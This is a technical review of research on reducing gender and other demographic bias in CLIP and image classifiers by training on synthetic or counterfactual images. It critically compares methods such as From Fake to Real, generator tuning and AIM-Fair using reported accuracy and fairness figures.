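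Two of the measures had little room to improve. The original model's gender recall differed by only 0.17 points between men and women. One of the ten mixes narrowed that gap, to 0.07, but lowered recall for both groups, and the other nine widened it. The same model had shown a gap of 14.43 points on real photographs from Conceptual Captions, so testing on those photographs after fine-tuning would have been more informative.

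The original gender gap in self-similarity on FairFace was also just 0.03. Wolfe and Caliskan had found a similar gender gap of 0.026 in OpenAI's CLIP, but larger gaps between White and Indian people (0.053) and between infants and people in their forties (0.119), so race or age would have been a harder test of the method. A model can close the gap by representing everyone as more alike. Training only on gender-swapped images raised self-similarity from 0.45 to 0.58 for men and from 0.48 to 0.59 for women.

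Person preference started at 0.73 for men and 0.05 for women, a gap of 0.68 that left plenty of room for improvement. Sirotkin and colleagues highlight four mixes with edited images that made it higher and more balanced. Two other mixes widened the gap, to 0.77 and 0.79. Training on real photographs of men alone narrowed it to 0.07, but that is not a sensible remedy for bias. The team reports a single result for each mix and no error ranges, so it is hard to tell which of these changes would recur.

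The edits did not seem to harm performance across age and skin tone. The team checked this with labels from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), which describe people in Conceptual Captions. The original model ranked the right image first for 37.6% of captions, compared with 41.6% after fine-tuning on balanced real photographs and 40.5–41.5% after fine-tuning on the four mixes that pair one real gender with one edited gender. Results also improved for people with darker skin, though the test included only 318 such images. Some improvement was to be expected because the models had trained on the same collection.

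### Smaller gaps can mean worse recognition

On FACET, fine-tuning sometimes narrowed the gap between men and women by making the model worse at recognising both. Training only on gender-swapped images nearly closed the recall gap for doctors, an improvement in equality of opportunity that Sirotkin and colleagues count as a success. But recall fell from 28% to 15% for male doctors and from 22% to 14% for female doctors, so worst-group accuracy fell by eight points.

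The results for nurses have the same problem. When the team trained the model on real images of women and images of men edited from photographs of women, the gender gap in recall shrank from 7.5 to 2.9 points, but the model recognised only 2.8% of male nurses and 5.6% of female nurses. Training on all the images together raised recall for nurses to 57% for men and 69% for women, although the gap grew to nearly 12 points. Recall for patients, however, fell from 85% to 48% for men and from 91% to 39% for women.

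The samples are also small. FACET has 95 male and 99 female doctors who met the team's criteria, and 70 male nurses. With groups of these sizes, a model that recognised men and women equally well would still show an average gap of about 3.7 points by chance. The original model's gap of 5.9 points is not far above that, and the gap of 3.0 after training on gender-swapped images is below it. Testing every model on the same photographs makes the comparisons somewhat more reliable, but differences of about a point still mean little.

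### Does CLIP read gender from clothing?

Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that CLIP may learn to associate gender mainly with clothing and context instead of physical features. As evidence, they cite the fall in recall for men to 81% and 88% in the two mixes of real women and edited men, which they attribute to switching gender. But the team switched gender in only one of those mixes. In the other, they redrew men as men, and recall still fell by more than ten points, so something else about the edited images must have contributed.

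The two mixes with no real photographs make a cleaner comparison. Redrawing people as the same gender left recall for men at 95.66%, whereas swapping their gender reduced it to 29.52%. In the swapped images, people labelled as men wear women's clothes and vice versa, so a model that relied on clothing would learn the association backwards. Such a model should also mislabel real women, but recall for women stayed at 98.29%. Clothing can therefore explain at most part of the drop in recall for men.

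The team's own test of the original CLIP is evidence against the suggestion that it judged gender mainly by clothes. Pinpoint makes a male and a female version of every photograph, with the same clothes and hair in both. If the test used both versions, the face conflicted with the original clothing in about half the images. A model that judged mainly by clothes would have got about half the images wrong, but CLIP recognised 92% of the men and 97% of the women.

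Smith and colleagues got a very different result when they pasted random FairFace faces onto people in COCO photographs. CLIP's accuracy at recognising the intended gender fell from 93.6% to 67.9%. This suggests that the rest of the picture can affect CLIP's prediction more than the face does, although badly fitted faces could also have lowered accuracy. BrushNet blends the new skin into the photograph and can change hands and arms as well, which may explain why the Pinpoint images were easier to classify.

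*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured how much gender information different parts of a COCO photograph contain. The team trained classifiers on altered versions of the images and scored them by AUC, where 50% is chance. Classifiers scored 93.4% with the full photograph and 92.7% with only the person. When a rectangle hid the person, the score was still 70.8%. Even the average colour of the picture gave 58.0%, probably because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields. Context therefore contains usable clues about gender, but they add little when the person is visible.

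CLIP can recognise gender from images that don't show clothing. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* reports results for a larger version of CLIP on faces cropped from smartphone photographs.

The ViT-L/14 model in this 2026 benchmark labelled 97.6% of men and 93.7% of women correctly. Given only the area around the eyes, it labelled 98.8% of men correctly but only 54.9% of women, so it tended to label people as men when it had little visual information. CLIP seems able to use both the face and its surroundings, and fine-tuning can change how much it relies on each.

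### Edited images compared with balanced real photographs

Unlike the two earlier experiments, this one includes a comparison with real photographs balanced by gender, which make up one of its ten mixes. That mix narrowed the gap in person preference from 0.68 to 0.30 but slightly widened the average gap on FACET. All three mixes with gender-swapped images and no unswapped ones did better on both measures. This is some evidence that edited images can provide a benefit that balancing real photographs does not. The evidence is weaker on FACET, where real photographs of women alone reduced the gap more than three of the four mixes of real and edited images did.

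Three pairs of mixes differ only in whether the edits change the person's gender, so comparing them tests whether swapping gender has an effect beyond that of other edits. In all three pairs, swapping gender gave a smaller gap in person preference and on FACET. In two of the three, it gave a larger gap in gender recall.

The most direct test of counterfactual sets would use both edited versions of each photograph without the originals, but none of the ten mixes does this. Where real men appear with women edited from the same photographs, the scenes match, but the model could learn to tell men from women by traces of the editing, since only the women are edited.

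In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to that missing one. They replaced whole people in COCO photographs, made 30 versions per gender, and kept the version that best matched the prompt and the original's objects and colours. They then trained models to list the objects in a picture and tested them on real photographs, averaging the results over five training runs.

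The Pinpoint experiment measured reliance on context by hiding the people in the test photographs and having the models predict their gender. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs predicted one gender 6.3 times as often as the other. Oversampling real photographs to balance the data reduced the ratio to 3.8 but lowered the model's precision score from 66.4 to 62.6. Training only on edited images, with both genders in every scene, reduced the ratio to 1.1 and left precision almost unchanged at 66.0. Adding edited images to the original photographs raised precision slightly, to 66.9, but reduced the ratio only to 4.6.

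## Why mixing real and synthetic images can create a new bias: From Fake to Real

Hirota and colleagues' edited images helped much less when mixed with the original photographs. One reason is that the biased photographs were still in the training data. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) describe another in *From Fake to Real*. When synthetic images fill the gaps in a biased dataset, whether an image is synthetic becomes correlated with its label, and a model can learn that correlation instead of the task.

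### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 2,000 photographs for training a model to recognise smiles, and most men in them smile while most women do not. To even out the numbers, the developer generates 800 images of smiling women and 800 of unsmiling men.

| Images | Smiling | Not smiling | Share smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real men | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Real women | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Synthetic men | 0 | 800 | 0% |
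| Synthetic women | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| All men | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| All women | 900 | 900 | 50% |

Gender alone no longer predicts smiling, and neither does the source of the image, since half of the real people and half of the synthetic people smile. But the two together predict it very well, because every synthetic woman smiles and only 10% of real women do. A model could ignore mouths, label real men and synthetic women as smiling and everyone else as unsmiling, and be right on 3,400 of the 3,600 images, or 94%. Guessing from gender alone would have been right on 90% of the original photographs. The extra images therefore allow a more accurate shortcut, and a model that used it would still get every smiling woman wrong in real photographs.

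Qraitem and colleagues call this way of filling gaps uniform balancing. Additive balancing, which Ramaswamy and colleagues used with their GAN faces, adds the same number of synthetic images to every group. If the developer generated 400 images of each of the four kinds, gender and smiling would be unrelated in the synthetic images but still linked in the real ones, and 72% of men and 28% of women would smile across the whole dataset. Additive balancing therefore weakens the old shortcut instead of replacing it with a new one, as uniform balancing does.

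### The theorem

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images can never remove the problem completely. Let Y be the label, B the attribute that should not matter and G the source of the image, real or synthetic. Write n(y, b) for the number of images in the original dataset D that have label y and belong to group b. Suppose that for some pair of labels, y and y′, and some pair of groups, b and b′,

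$$n(y,b) > n(y,b') \quad \text{and} \quad n(y',b') > n(y',b)$$

In the example, men outnumber women among the smiling faces and women outnumber men among the unsmiling ones. Then for every dataset $\bar{D}$ made by adding synthetic images to D,

$$P_{\bar{D}}(Y \mid B, G) \neq P_{\bar{D}}(Y)$$

Knowing both an image's group and its source always reveals something about its label. The proof is by contradiction. If group and source together revealed nothing, smiling would be equally common among the real men and real women in the new dataset. But the new dataset contains the same real images as before, and in those images the rates differ.

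This argument holds for any link between B and Y in the real images, so the two conditions are stricter than necessary. The theorem covers only adding images. It would not apply if a developer discarded photographs until 100 of each kind remained, though this would remove 80% of the real data. The theorem also shows only that the clue exists, and a model can use it only if it can tell real images from synthetic ones.

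A more recent theoretical result shows how much depends on that ability. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, study uniform balancing for two groups and a yes-or-no label. They prove that, under certain conditions, it narrows the gap between the groups' true positive rates. As the sample grows and the generator's error shrinks, the gap approaches that of a classifier trained on perfectly balanced real data. They measure the generator's error as the total variation distance, ε, between real and synthetic images of the same kind. No detector shown equal numbers of each can exceed an accuracy of (1 + ε)/2. As ε approaches zero, the detector's accuracy therefore falls to chance, and the clue that the theorem guarantees becomes useless to the model.

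### Do models use the clue?

Images from current generators still differ from real ones, and networks readily pick up the difference. Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, trained one network to tell handwritten 2s from 4s and another to distinguish two ultrasound views of the heart. In the most extreme version, all the training images of one class were real and all those of the other were synthetic. The heart network did well on test images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy was close to zero on those that broke it. The digit network showed a similar trend. The effect disappeared when each class had equal numbers of real and synthetic images.

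Accuracy fell more abruptly for the heart views than for the digits as the imbalance grew. Babu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks make networks rely on easy clues, but the heart network also had only 400 training images per class, compared with 6,000 for the digits. In both tasks, a network could predict the label from an image's source alone, as it could predict gender in the Pinpoint mixes that paired real men with edited women. In the smile example, a model has to combine source with gender, which may be harder to learn.

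The evidence that models learn this combined clue is less direct. Qraitem and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of models trained on mixed data and found that real and synthetic images formed separate clusters. Models trained with uniform balancing also reached only 68.7% accuracy on their worst group of synthetic images, compared with 89.2% for the team's own method. But a model that had learned the combined clue should do worst on opposite groups in the two kinds of image, for example smiling women in real photographs and unsmiling women in synthetic ones. The paper doesn't report which groups did worst.

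Mixing doesn't always fail. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, redraw only the part of a real photograph that determines its label, such as a bird or a person's hair, and keep the rest. They use these edits to supply the rare combinations, so the theorem applies in full. Yet after training on real and edited images together, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. On CelebA's blond-hair recognition task, it rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 87.3%. The edited images share their backgrounds with real ones, so whether an image is real or edited may be a weaker clue. The team also filtered out failed edits and gave the remaining ones extra weight in training. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, a 2026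 review, describes medical-imaging work in which mixing made classifiers more consistent across demographic groups.

### Training on synthetic images first

Qraitem and colleagues propose From Fake to Real (FFR), which keeps the two kinds of image apart by training a model first on a balanced synthetic dataset and then on the original photographs. Within each stage every image has the same source, so the model can't use the source to predict the label. The photographs are still biased, and the model could relearn that bias in the second stage. FFR relies on the features learned in the first stage surviving the second, and developers can add a standard debiasing method to the second stage as further protection.

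The team tested FFR on three datasets, each with a misleading attribute. In CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the model had to recognise smiles, and the attribute was gender. In UTKFace it had to recognise gender, and the attribute was age. In SpuCo Animals it had to tell big dogs from small dogs and landbirds from waterbirds, and the attribute was the background. To vary the bias, the team discarded images from the rarer groups until 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of each class came from its majority group. SpuCo Animals starts at 95%. The classifier was a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion made the synthetic images, and every method received the same number.

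FFR matched or beat both kinds of mixing at every bias rate on all three datasets, by up to 20 points of worst-group accuracy. As bias increased, the mixed models got worse on the two face datasets, while FFR stayed fairly steady. Overall, worst-group accuracy averaged 70.3% for FFR and 52.6% for additive balancing. Adding a standard debiasing method to additive balancing raised it to 69.0%, still slightly below FFR alone. FFR also did better with a vision transformer on CelebA-HQ, reaching 82.8%, compared with 64.9% for uniform balancing and 60.1% for additive balancing. UTKFace remained difficult for every method, and FFR averaged only 56.2% there.

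### Why the order matters

On SpuCo Animals, the team also ran each stage alone and the two stages in reverse order. The table shows these results alongside those for mixing, all averaged over the bias rates. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies for each group.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6 ± 5.4% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2 ± 0.3% | 77.0% |
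| Mixed, additive balancing | 48.9 ± 5.8% | 76.8% |
| Mixed, uniform balancing | 59.5 ± 8.2% | 75.6% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6 ± 5.4% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real (FFR) | 72.6 ± 2.3% | 83.4% |

Finishing training on real photographs raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points compared with finishing on synthetic images. Balanced accuracy was almost the same in both orders, so the order mainly changed how evenly errors were spread across groups.

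Training on real images and then on synthetic ones also keeps the two sources separate, but its worst-group accuracy was no better than that of uniform balancing. Avoiding the shortcut therefore can't fully explain FFR's success. Part of the gain probably comes from ending on the same kind of images as the test set. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning, 2025) compared mixing with synthetic-then-real training on datasets where both sources had the same proportion of each class, so an image's source didn't help predict its class. Synthetic-then-real training still did better in 635 of 810 comparisons. The clearest exception was a convolutional network trained on photographs and line drawings, which did better with mixing. For object detection, *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025)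 reports that synthetic-then-real training did better in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The second stage may also need a very low learning rate. Qraitem and colleagues list rates for FFR as low as 10⁻⁹, presumably for the second stage, since a model could learn almost nothing in the first at that rate. Training on real photographs would then barely change the network's weights. On SpuCo Animals, however, the basic version of FFR kept updating its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals to suit the images it processes. Some of the rise from 51.2% to 72.6% could come from this adjustment to the look of photographs, with little relearning of how to tell a big dog from a small one.

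Fine-tuning CLIP on counterfactual images follows the weaker order. Howard and colleagues and the Harvard and Adobe team both started with a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images and finished training it on synthetic ones. That order still nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on SpuCo Animals compared with no synthetic training. On CelebA faces, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *AIM-Fair* that it raised worst-group accuracy from 71.5% to 82.7%, while mixing reached only 73.7%. They try to improve it further by updating only some of the model's parameters. But a model that finishes on generated images has adapted to them, which may partly explain why CLIP lost accuracy on ImageNet. The comparison is loose, because CLIP's original training was far larger than the first stage here and wasn't limited to one task.

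Reversing the order for CLIP would mean repeating its original training, and the biased web data might bring the bias back. An easier option would be to end with a short stage on real photographs balanced by group, or to freeze most of the network during that stage. None of the three CLIP experiments included this, although the Harvard and Adobe team blended their model with the original CLIP for a similar purpose. Howard and colleagues suggested mixing real images into the fine-tuning to protect accuracy, but unless those images were also balanced, they would reintroduce a weaker version of the original link, as in additive balancing.

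### How much of the gain comes from balance?

The Harvard and Adobe experiment had no control that used unbalanced synthetic images. Qraitem and colleagues ran that control on CelebA-HQ. Worst-group accuracy averaged 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% when the first stage of training used synthetic images with the same bias as the photographs, and 82.3% when it used balanced ones. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from adding synthetic images, and slightly more than half came from balancing them.

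Leaving gender out of the prompts and accepting Stable Diffusion's default mix gave 77.6%. That mix was evidently less skewed than the biased training set, but explicit balancing still added almost five points. Degrading the synthetic faces with blur, pixelation and noise lowered FFR's worst-group accuracy on UTKFace from 56.2% to 50.6%, which was still well ahead of mixing.

### Tuning the generator to each group

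FFR can only be as balanced as the images it starts from, and generators don't always follow their prompts. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion for waterbirds on land. More than half of the examples they show contained water, even though the prompt excluded it. To address this, they fine-tune the generator on the dataset's own photographs, one group at a time, so that its images resemble the real ones more closely.

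The researchers compare three ways to tune the image generator. LoRA keeps the generator's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. DreamBooth teaches the generator to associate a new token with a set of example images, here 100 from each group. It was designed to learn a single subject, such as one dog, from three to five pictures, but a group like "blond men" contains many different people. The third method, Clustered DreamBooth, therefore sorts each group's photographs into visually similar clusters and tunes a generator for each cluster. CelebA has four groups with 20 clusters each, so this method requires 80 tuned generators.

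Each method produces 5,000 images per group. CLIP then scores them for how well they match the label and how closely they resemble the group's real photographs, and the team keeps the best 75%. Choosing the images at random instead lowered worst-group accuracy by about three points. The team trains a ResNet-50 on the synthetic images, then trains only its last layer on the real ones. Freezing the rest of the network prevents the biased photographs from changing its learned features.

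The table gives worst-group accuracy, first on the usual version of each dataset and then on a version with 99.9% bias. GroupDRO and SELF use no synthetic images. GroupDRO focuses training on the group where the model is currently least accurate, and SELF retrains the last layer on selected images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 63.7%; 29.0% | 47.8%; 31.7% | 74.3%; 31.0% |
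| FFR, rerun by the team | 69.5%; 57.3% | 68.9%; 22.8% | 67.4%; 55.0% |
| Untuned Stable Diffusion | 74.6%; 69.9% | 76.4%; 77.1% | 62.0%; 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5%; 61.5% | 82.3%; 73.5% | 68.6%; 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3%; 82.4% | 82.1%; 78.8% | 57.9%; 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1%; 84.2% | 84.1%; 81.8% | 76.0%; 60.5% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4%; 23.5% | 88.9%; 27.2% | 81.6%; 30.5% |
| SELF | 93.0%; 25.5% | 83.9%; 45.6% | 65.9%; 0.6% |

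On the usual versions of the three datasets, GroupDRO beat Clustered DreamBooth by three to six points. SELF did better than Clustered DreamBooth on Waterbirds, about the same on CelebA and worse on UTKFace. A developer with a moderately biased dataset and group labels therefore has little reason to generate images. At 99.9% bias, however, GroupDRO and SELF have almost no examples of the rare groups, and every method that used the new two-stage training beat them, mostly by more than 30 points.

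Tuning the generator helped less consistently. On the usual versions of the three datasets, Clustered DreamBooth averaged 82.7%, compared with 71.0% for the untuned generator. At 99.9% bias, it averaged 75.5%, compared with 76.0% for plain DreamBooth, 71.6% for the untuned generator and 66.5% for LoRA. With so few photographs of the rare groups, the team had to produce blond men from a generator tuned on blond women. This worked well for hair colour but badly for young girls in UTKFace, whose images came from generators tuned on boys. Some of those images showed boys, and others were black and white or looked nothing like the dataset.

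Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, found a similar limit with rare pet breeds. They trained generators on 20 to 50 photographs of each breed and added 500 generated images per breed to the real data. With LoRA-tuned Stable Diffusion, the accuracy gap between common and rare breeds narrowed from 12.8 to 11.1 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in three training runs. Images from a GAN widened the gap to 15.4 points. They attribute the wider gap to the GAN's images, which were nearly identical to each other and unlike the real animals. But only the rare breeds had generated images, so the classifier may also have learned to associate a synthetic look with those breeds.

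Basu and colleagues also tested mixing directly, using images from Clustered DreamBooth. When they added balanced synthetic images to the CelebA photographs and trained in one stage, worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, hardly better than with real images alone. When they mixed the two so that every group was the same size, it was 46.7%, compared with 84.1% for two-stage training. Dilution can't explain the 46.7% result, because that dataset was balanced, but the result fits a model using gender and source together as a clue. However, the two-stage version also froze most of the network while training on photographs, which may explain part of the difference. The gap was smaller on UTKFace, where the best mix reached 74.8% and two-stage training reached 76.0%.

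After training only on images from a well-tuned generator (Clustered DreamBooth), the classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. The second stage, which used real photographs, raised each figure by less than a percentage point. With untuned Stable Diffusion, the second stage lowered worst-group accuracy on UTKFace from 68.0% to 62.0%, so retraining even a single layer on biased data can bring back some of the bias.

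This may also be why FFR, which retrains the whole network, did poorly in the team's rerun. On CelebA at 99.9% bias, it scored 22.8%, below the model trained only on real images. Qraitem and colleagues had found it stable at that bias rate on CelebA-HQ, but the tasks differ, since one involves blond hair and the other smiling. Basu and colleagues argue that FFR needs extensive tuning of its training settings to avoid relearning the bias, and the tiny learning rates in the original paper support this. That tuning requires a validation set with enough examples of the rare groups, which a developer with a severely biased dataset may not have.

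The loss in overall accuracy is hard to judge from the follow-up. For CelebA, it reports an average group accuracy of 94.9% with real images alone and 88.4% with Clustered DreamBooth. The 94.9% must give larger groups more weight, because a plain average over four groups can't exceed 87% when the worst group's accuracy is 47.8%. The 88.4% may not be weighted the same way. Both papers also train classifiers for a single task, so neither measures how the procedure would affect the many other abilities of a model like CLIP.

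## Updating only some parameters: AIM-Fair on face attributes

AIM-Fair, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the 2025 CVPR conference, starts with a face classifier trained on biased photographs and fine-tunes it on balanced generated faces. Basu and colleagues use real and generated images in the opposite order. During fine-tuning, AIM-Fair holds some parameters fixed to protect accuracy on real photographs.

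In the main test, the classifier decides whether a person is smiling, and gender is the protected attribute, which should not affect the answer. The team drew 20,000 training photographs from CelebA, 90% of which fitted a link between gender and smiling. Trained on these, the classifier recognised 95.4% of smiling women but only 71.5% of smiling men. The team then used Stable Diffusion to generate 5,000 faces for each of the four combinations of gender and smiling or not smiling.

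These are new images rather than counterfactual pairs, so the groups match only in their number of images. The prompts determine each synthetic face's labels, so the real photographs don't need gender labels.

Matched pairs of face images have their own problems. Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement*, show GAN edits in which the female versions have darker lipstick and exaggerated smiles, a serious fault in training data for a smile classifier. Edited photographs can also inherit the skew of their source collection. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes CelebA-CF, a set of edited CelebA faces in which most people with blond hair are still women.

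### Equalized odds

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion. It requires a classifier to be right equally often for both groups, separately for each true answer. With two possible answers, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{odds}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} \left|P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, S=0) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, S=1)\right|$$

Here Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction and S is the protected attribute. Equalized odds also counts mistakes on people who are not smiling, unlike equality of opportunity, which the Pinpoint experiment used.

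The gap can mislead on its own because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero, as An, Ding and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*. Such a classifier gets every member of some groups wrong, so worst-group accuracy reveals the failure.

Before fine-tuning, the smile classifier's accuracy differed between men and women by 14.9 points on unsmiling faces and 23.8 points on smiling ones. The formula averages these differences, which gives 19.4. Zhao and colleagues print a version of this formula, but their main results list the larger difference, 23.8, and their other figures follow the same pattern. Their reported gaps are therefore worst-case gaps, which are larger than the formula would give.

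### How AIM-Fair chooses the parameters

Fine-tuning on generated faces balances the training data as intended, but the images also look synthetic, which can harm accuracy on photographs. Zhao and colleagues want to update the parameters that respond to the balancing and leave alone those that respond to the synthetic appearance. They distinguish the two groups using three datasets: the biased real photographs (R), a biased synthetic set with the same skew (S₁) and a balanced synthetic set (S₂).

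For each dataset they compute the average gradient of the loss, which measures how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. They then take two differences for each parameter j:

$$\Delta_{1,j} = |g_{R,j} - g_{S_1,j}|, \qquad \Delta_{2,j} = |g_{S_1,j} - g_{S_2,j}|$$

R and S₁ have the same skew, so a large first difference should reflect the synthetic look of the images. S₁ and S₂ come from the same generator, so a large second difference should reflect the balance between groups.

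The rest of the procedure turns these differences into a mask:

1. Rank the parameters by the first difference, smallest first.
2. Rank them again by the second difference, largest first.
3. Take the top k from each ranking and keep only the parameters that appear in both lists.
4. Fine-tune on the balanced synthetic faces, updating the parameters in the mask and freezing the rest.

With learning rate η and a mask M that is 1 for selected parameters and 0 for the others, each training step is

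$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element, so a frozen parameter never changes.

A "parameter" here is a whole array of numbers, such as all the weights of one convolutional layer. The classifier, a ResNet-18, has 62 such arrays. The best results came with k = 55, which updates only the arrays that rank in the top 55 on both lists. Two lists of 55 drawn from 62 must share at least 48 entries, so the mask updates 48 to 55 arrays and freezes only 7 to 14.

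Zhao and colleagues equate k = 55 with about 88% of the model's parameters, but that percentage is 55 divided by 62, the length of each list before the intersection. The share of individual weights could be quite different, because about three-quarters of a ResNet-18's weights are in the last of its four stages, and they report that most of the selected parameters are in early layers.

### Results on real test photographs

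The team tested every model on real photographs and averaged the results over ten training runs. On UTKFace the task was to recognise gender, and the protected attribute was whether the person was White. The training set had 10,000 photographs with the same degree of skew, and the test set was balanced. Each cell gives accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, then the equalized-odds gap in percentage points.

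| Training | CelebA (smiling; gender protected) | UTKFace (gender; race protected) |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 89.2%; 71.5%; 23.8 | 88.9%; 79.6%; 16.6 |
| Synthetic faces only | 86.0%; 78.5%; 7.9 | 85.4%; 82.7%; 5.5 |
| Real and synthetic mixed | 89.8%; 73.7%; 22.0 | 90.3%; 82.1%; 11.9 |
| Full fine-tuning on synthetic faces | 88.8%; 82.7%; 6.8 | 87.9%; 83.0%; 5.4 |
| AIM-Fair | 89.0%; 84.2%; 6.1 | 88.3%; 84.3%; 4.8 |

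Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, with a smaller part from the mask that limits which parameters are updated. On CelebA, updating every parameter raised worst-group accuracy by 11.2 points, and the mask added another 1.5. On UTKFace, the gains were 3.4 and 1.3 points. Mixing real and synthetic images in training left most of the bias in place, as it did in the From Fake to Real experiments.

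Overall accuracy on CelebA hardly changed, but accuracy within the groups changed more. AIM-Fair raised accuracy on smiling men by 12.7 points and on unsmiling women by 4.6. It lowered accuracy on unsmiling men from 98.5% to 91.4% and on smiling women from 95.4% to 90.3%. Some of that loss should be expected from removing a shortcut, since the original classifier got easy answers right by relying on gender.

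Fine-tuning only the last layer on the synthetic faces raised worst-group accuracy to 77.4%, about half the gain from full fine-tuning. Some of the bias therefore seems to lie in the features that the earlier layers extract, which retraining the last layer cannot fully correct. Basu and colleagues could retrain the last layer alone because their earlier layers had already learned from balanced images.

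### How much does the mask matter?

The mask does better than freezing arrays at random. On CelebA, the best of four random selections reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, slightly below full fine-tuning. But a cruder method, freezing one block of layers at a time, recovers much of the advantage. Zhao and colleagues' best results with this method were 83.5% on CelebA and 83.6% on UTKFace. On UTKFace, that model's equalized-odds gap was within a tenth of a point of AIM-Fair's.

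Other settings affect the result at least as much as the mask does. AIM-Fair's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.8% with half as many synthetic faces as real ones, 84.2% with equal numbers, 81.3% with one and a half times as many, and 83.4% with twice as many. These figures show no steady trend, and the team reports no error ranges across its ten runs, so an advantage of 1.5 points is hard to separate from luck in choosing the settings.

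The biased synthetic set also needs roughly the right skew. Zhao and colleagues tried ratios of 4:6, 3:7 and 2:8 in place of the true 1:9 and concluded that the method still beat full fine-tuning. It did on accuracy and worst-group accuracy, but its equalized-odds gaps were 8.8, 7.7 and 7.3 points, all worse than the 6.8 from full fine-tuning. A developer without group labels would have to estimate the skew, for example from the classifier's errors on its training photographs.

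The mask looks more useful on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Zhao and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 71.1% after training on CelebA photographs, 84.0% after full fine-tuning and 87.8% with the mask. LoRA, which leaves all the original weights frozen, reached 86.2%, and its equalized-odds gap was slightly smaller than AIM-Fair's, at 3.1 points compared with 3.3. These two gaps do use the average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far the network can change, regardless of which parameters are limited.

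### Easy and hard tasks

When the protected attribute was age instead of gender, the mask mainly preserved accuracy. Full fine-tuning lowered the smile classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 87.9%, while AIM-Fair kept it at 90.2% and raised worst-group accuracy from 78.7% to 87.8%. The equalized-odds gap was slightly larger with the mask (5.4 points) than without it (4.4 points).

AIM-Fair has less to improve when a classifier already has little bias. In the test where the model classified gender and age was the protected attribute, the original model was already 93.5% accurate on its worst-performing group. AIM-Fair raised this to 93.9% but lowered overall accuracy by 1.2 points.

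The hardest task was judging whether someone was young, with gender as the protected attribute. AIM-Fair raised worst-group accuracy from 42.0% with ordinary training to 54.9%, with a gap of 28.2 points. That is still only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. One possible reason is that "young" is subjective. The generated images may reflect a different age cutoff from the one CelebA's annotators used, or different cutoffs for men and women, and more balanced images would not correct that mismatch.

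### Fresh images compared with altered photographs

DiGA, an earlier method, randomly varies the misleading features in real photographs without changing the target feature. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on smiling and gender, DiGA reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.9%, while full fine-tuning on newly generated images, without a mask, reached 82.7%. Images that aren't edits of real photographs can evidently work about as well as edited ones on this task. On the hard age task, DiGA had higher overall accuracy than AIM-Fair, at 80.0% against 78.2%.

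Shukla and colleagues modify photographs instead of using an image generator. They train a second classifier to recognise gender from the smile classifier's internal features, then alter each photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice, until the second classifier gets the gender wrong. They fine-tune the smile classifier on the original and altered versions together, with the correct smile label for both.

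On CelebA, this lowered the smile classifier's equalized-odds difference from 0.088 to 0.050, compared with 0.065 for training on GAN counterfactuals. For recognising big noses, though, the difference rose from 0.332 to 0.354 with the noise and to 0.392 with the GAN images. The smile result is hard to interpret because accuracy also rose, from 84.3% to 91.9%. A gain that large suggests the original classifier was undertrained, so further training on ordinary photographs might also have reduced the difference.

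### One prompt or fifty

To measure the effect of the prompts, Zhao and colleagues trained smile classifiers only on balanced synthetic faces and tested them on real CelebA photographs. The plain set of prompts had one description for each group, along the lines of "portrait face photo of a smiling male". GPT-4 wrote the other sets, which added details such as hair, glasses, jewellery and, in the last set, the angle of the head.

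| Prompts | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plain | 71.7% | 43.3% | 34.2 |
| 25 detailed | 81.9% | 69.7% | 16.3 |
| 50 detailed | 82.7% | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 50 detailed, with head poses | 86.0% | 78.5% | 7.9 |

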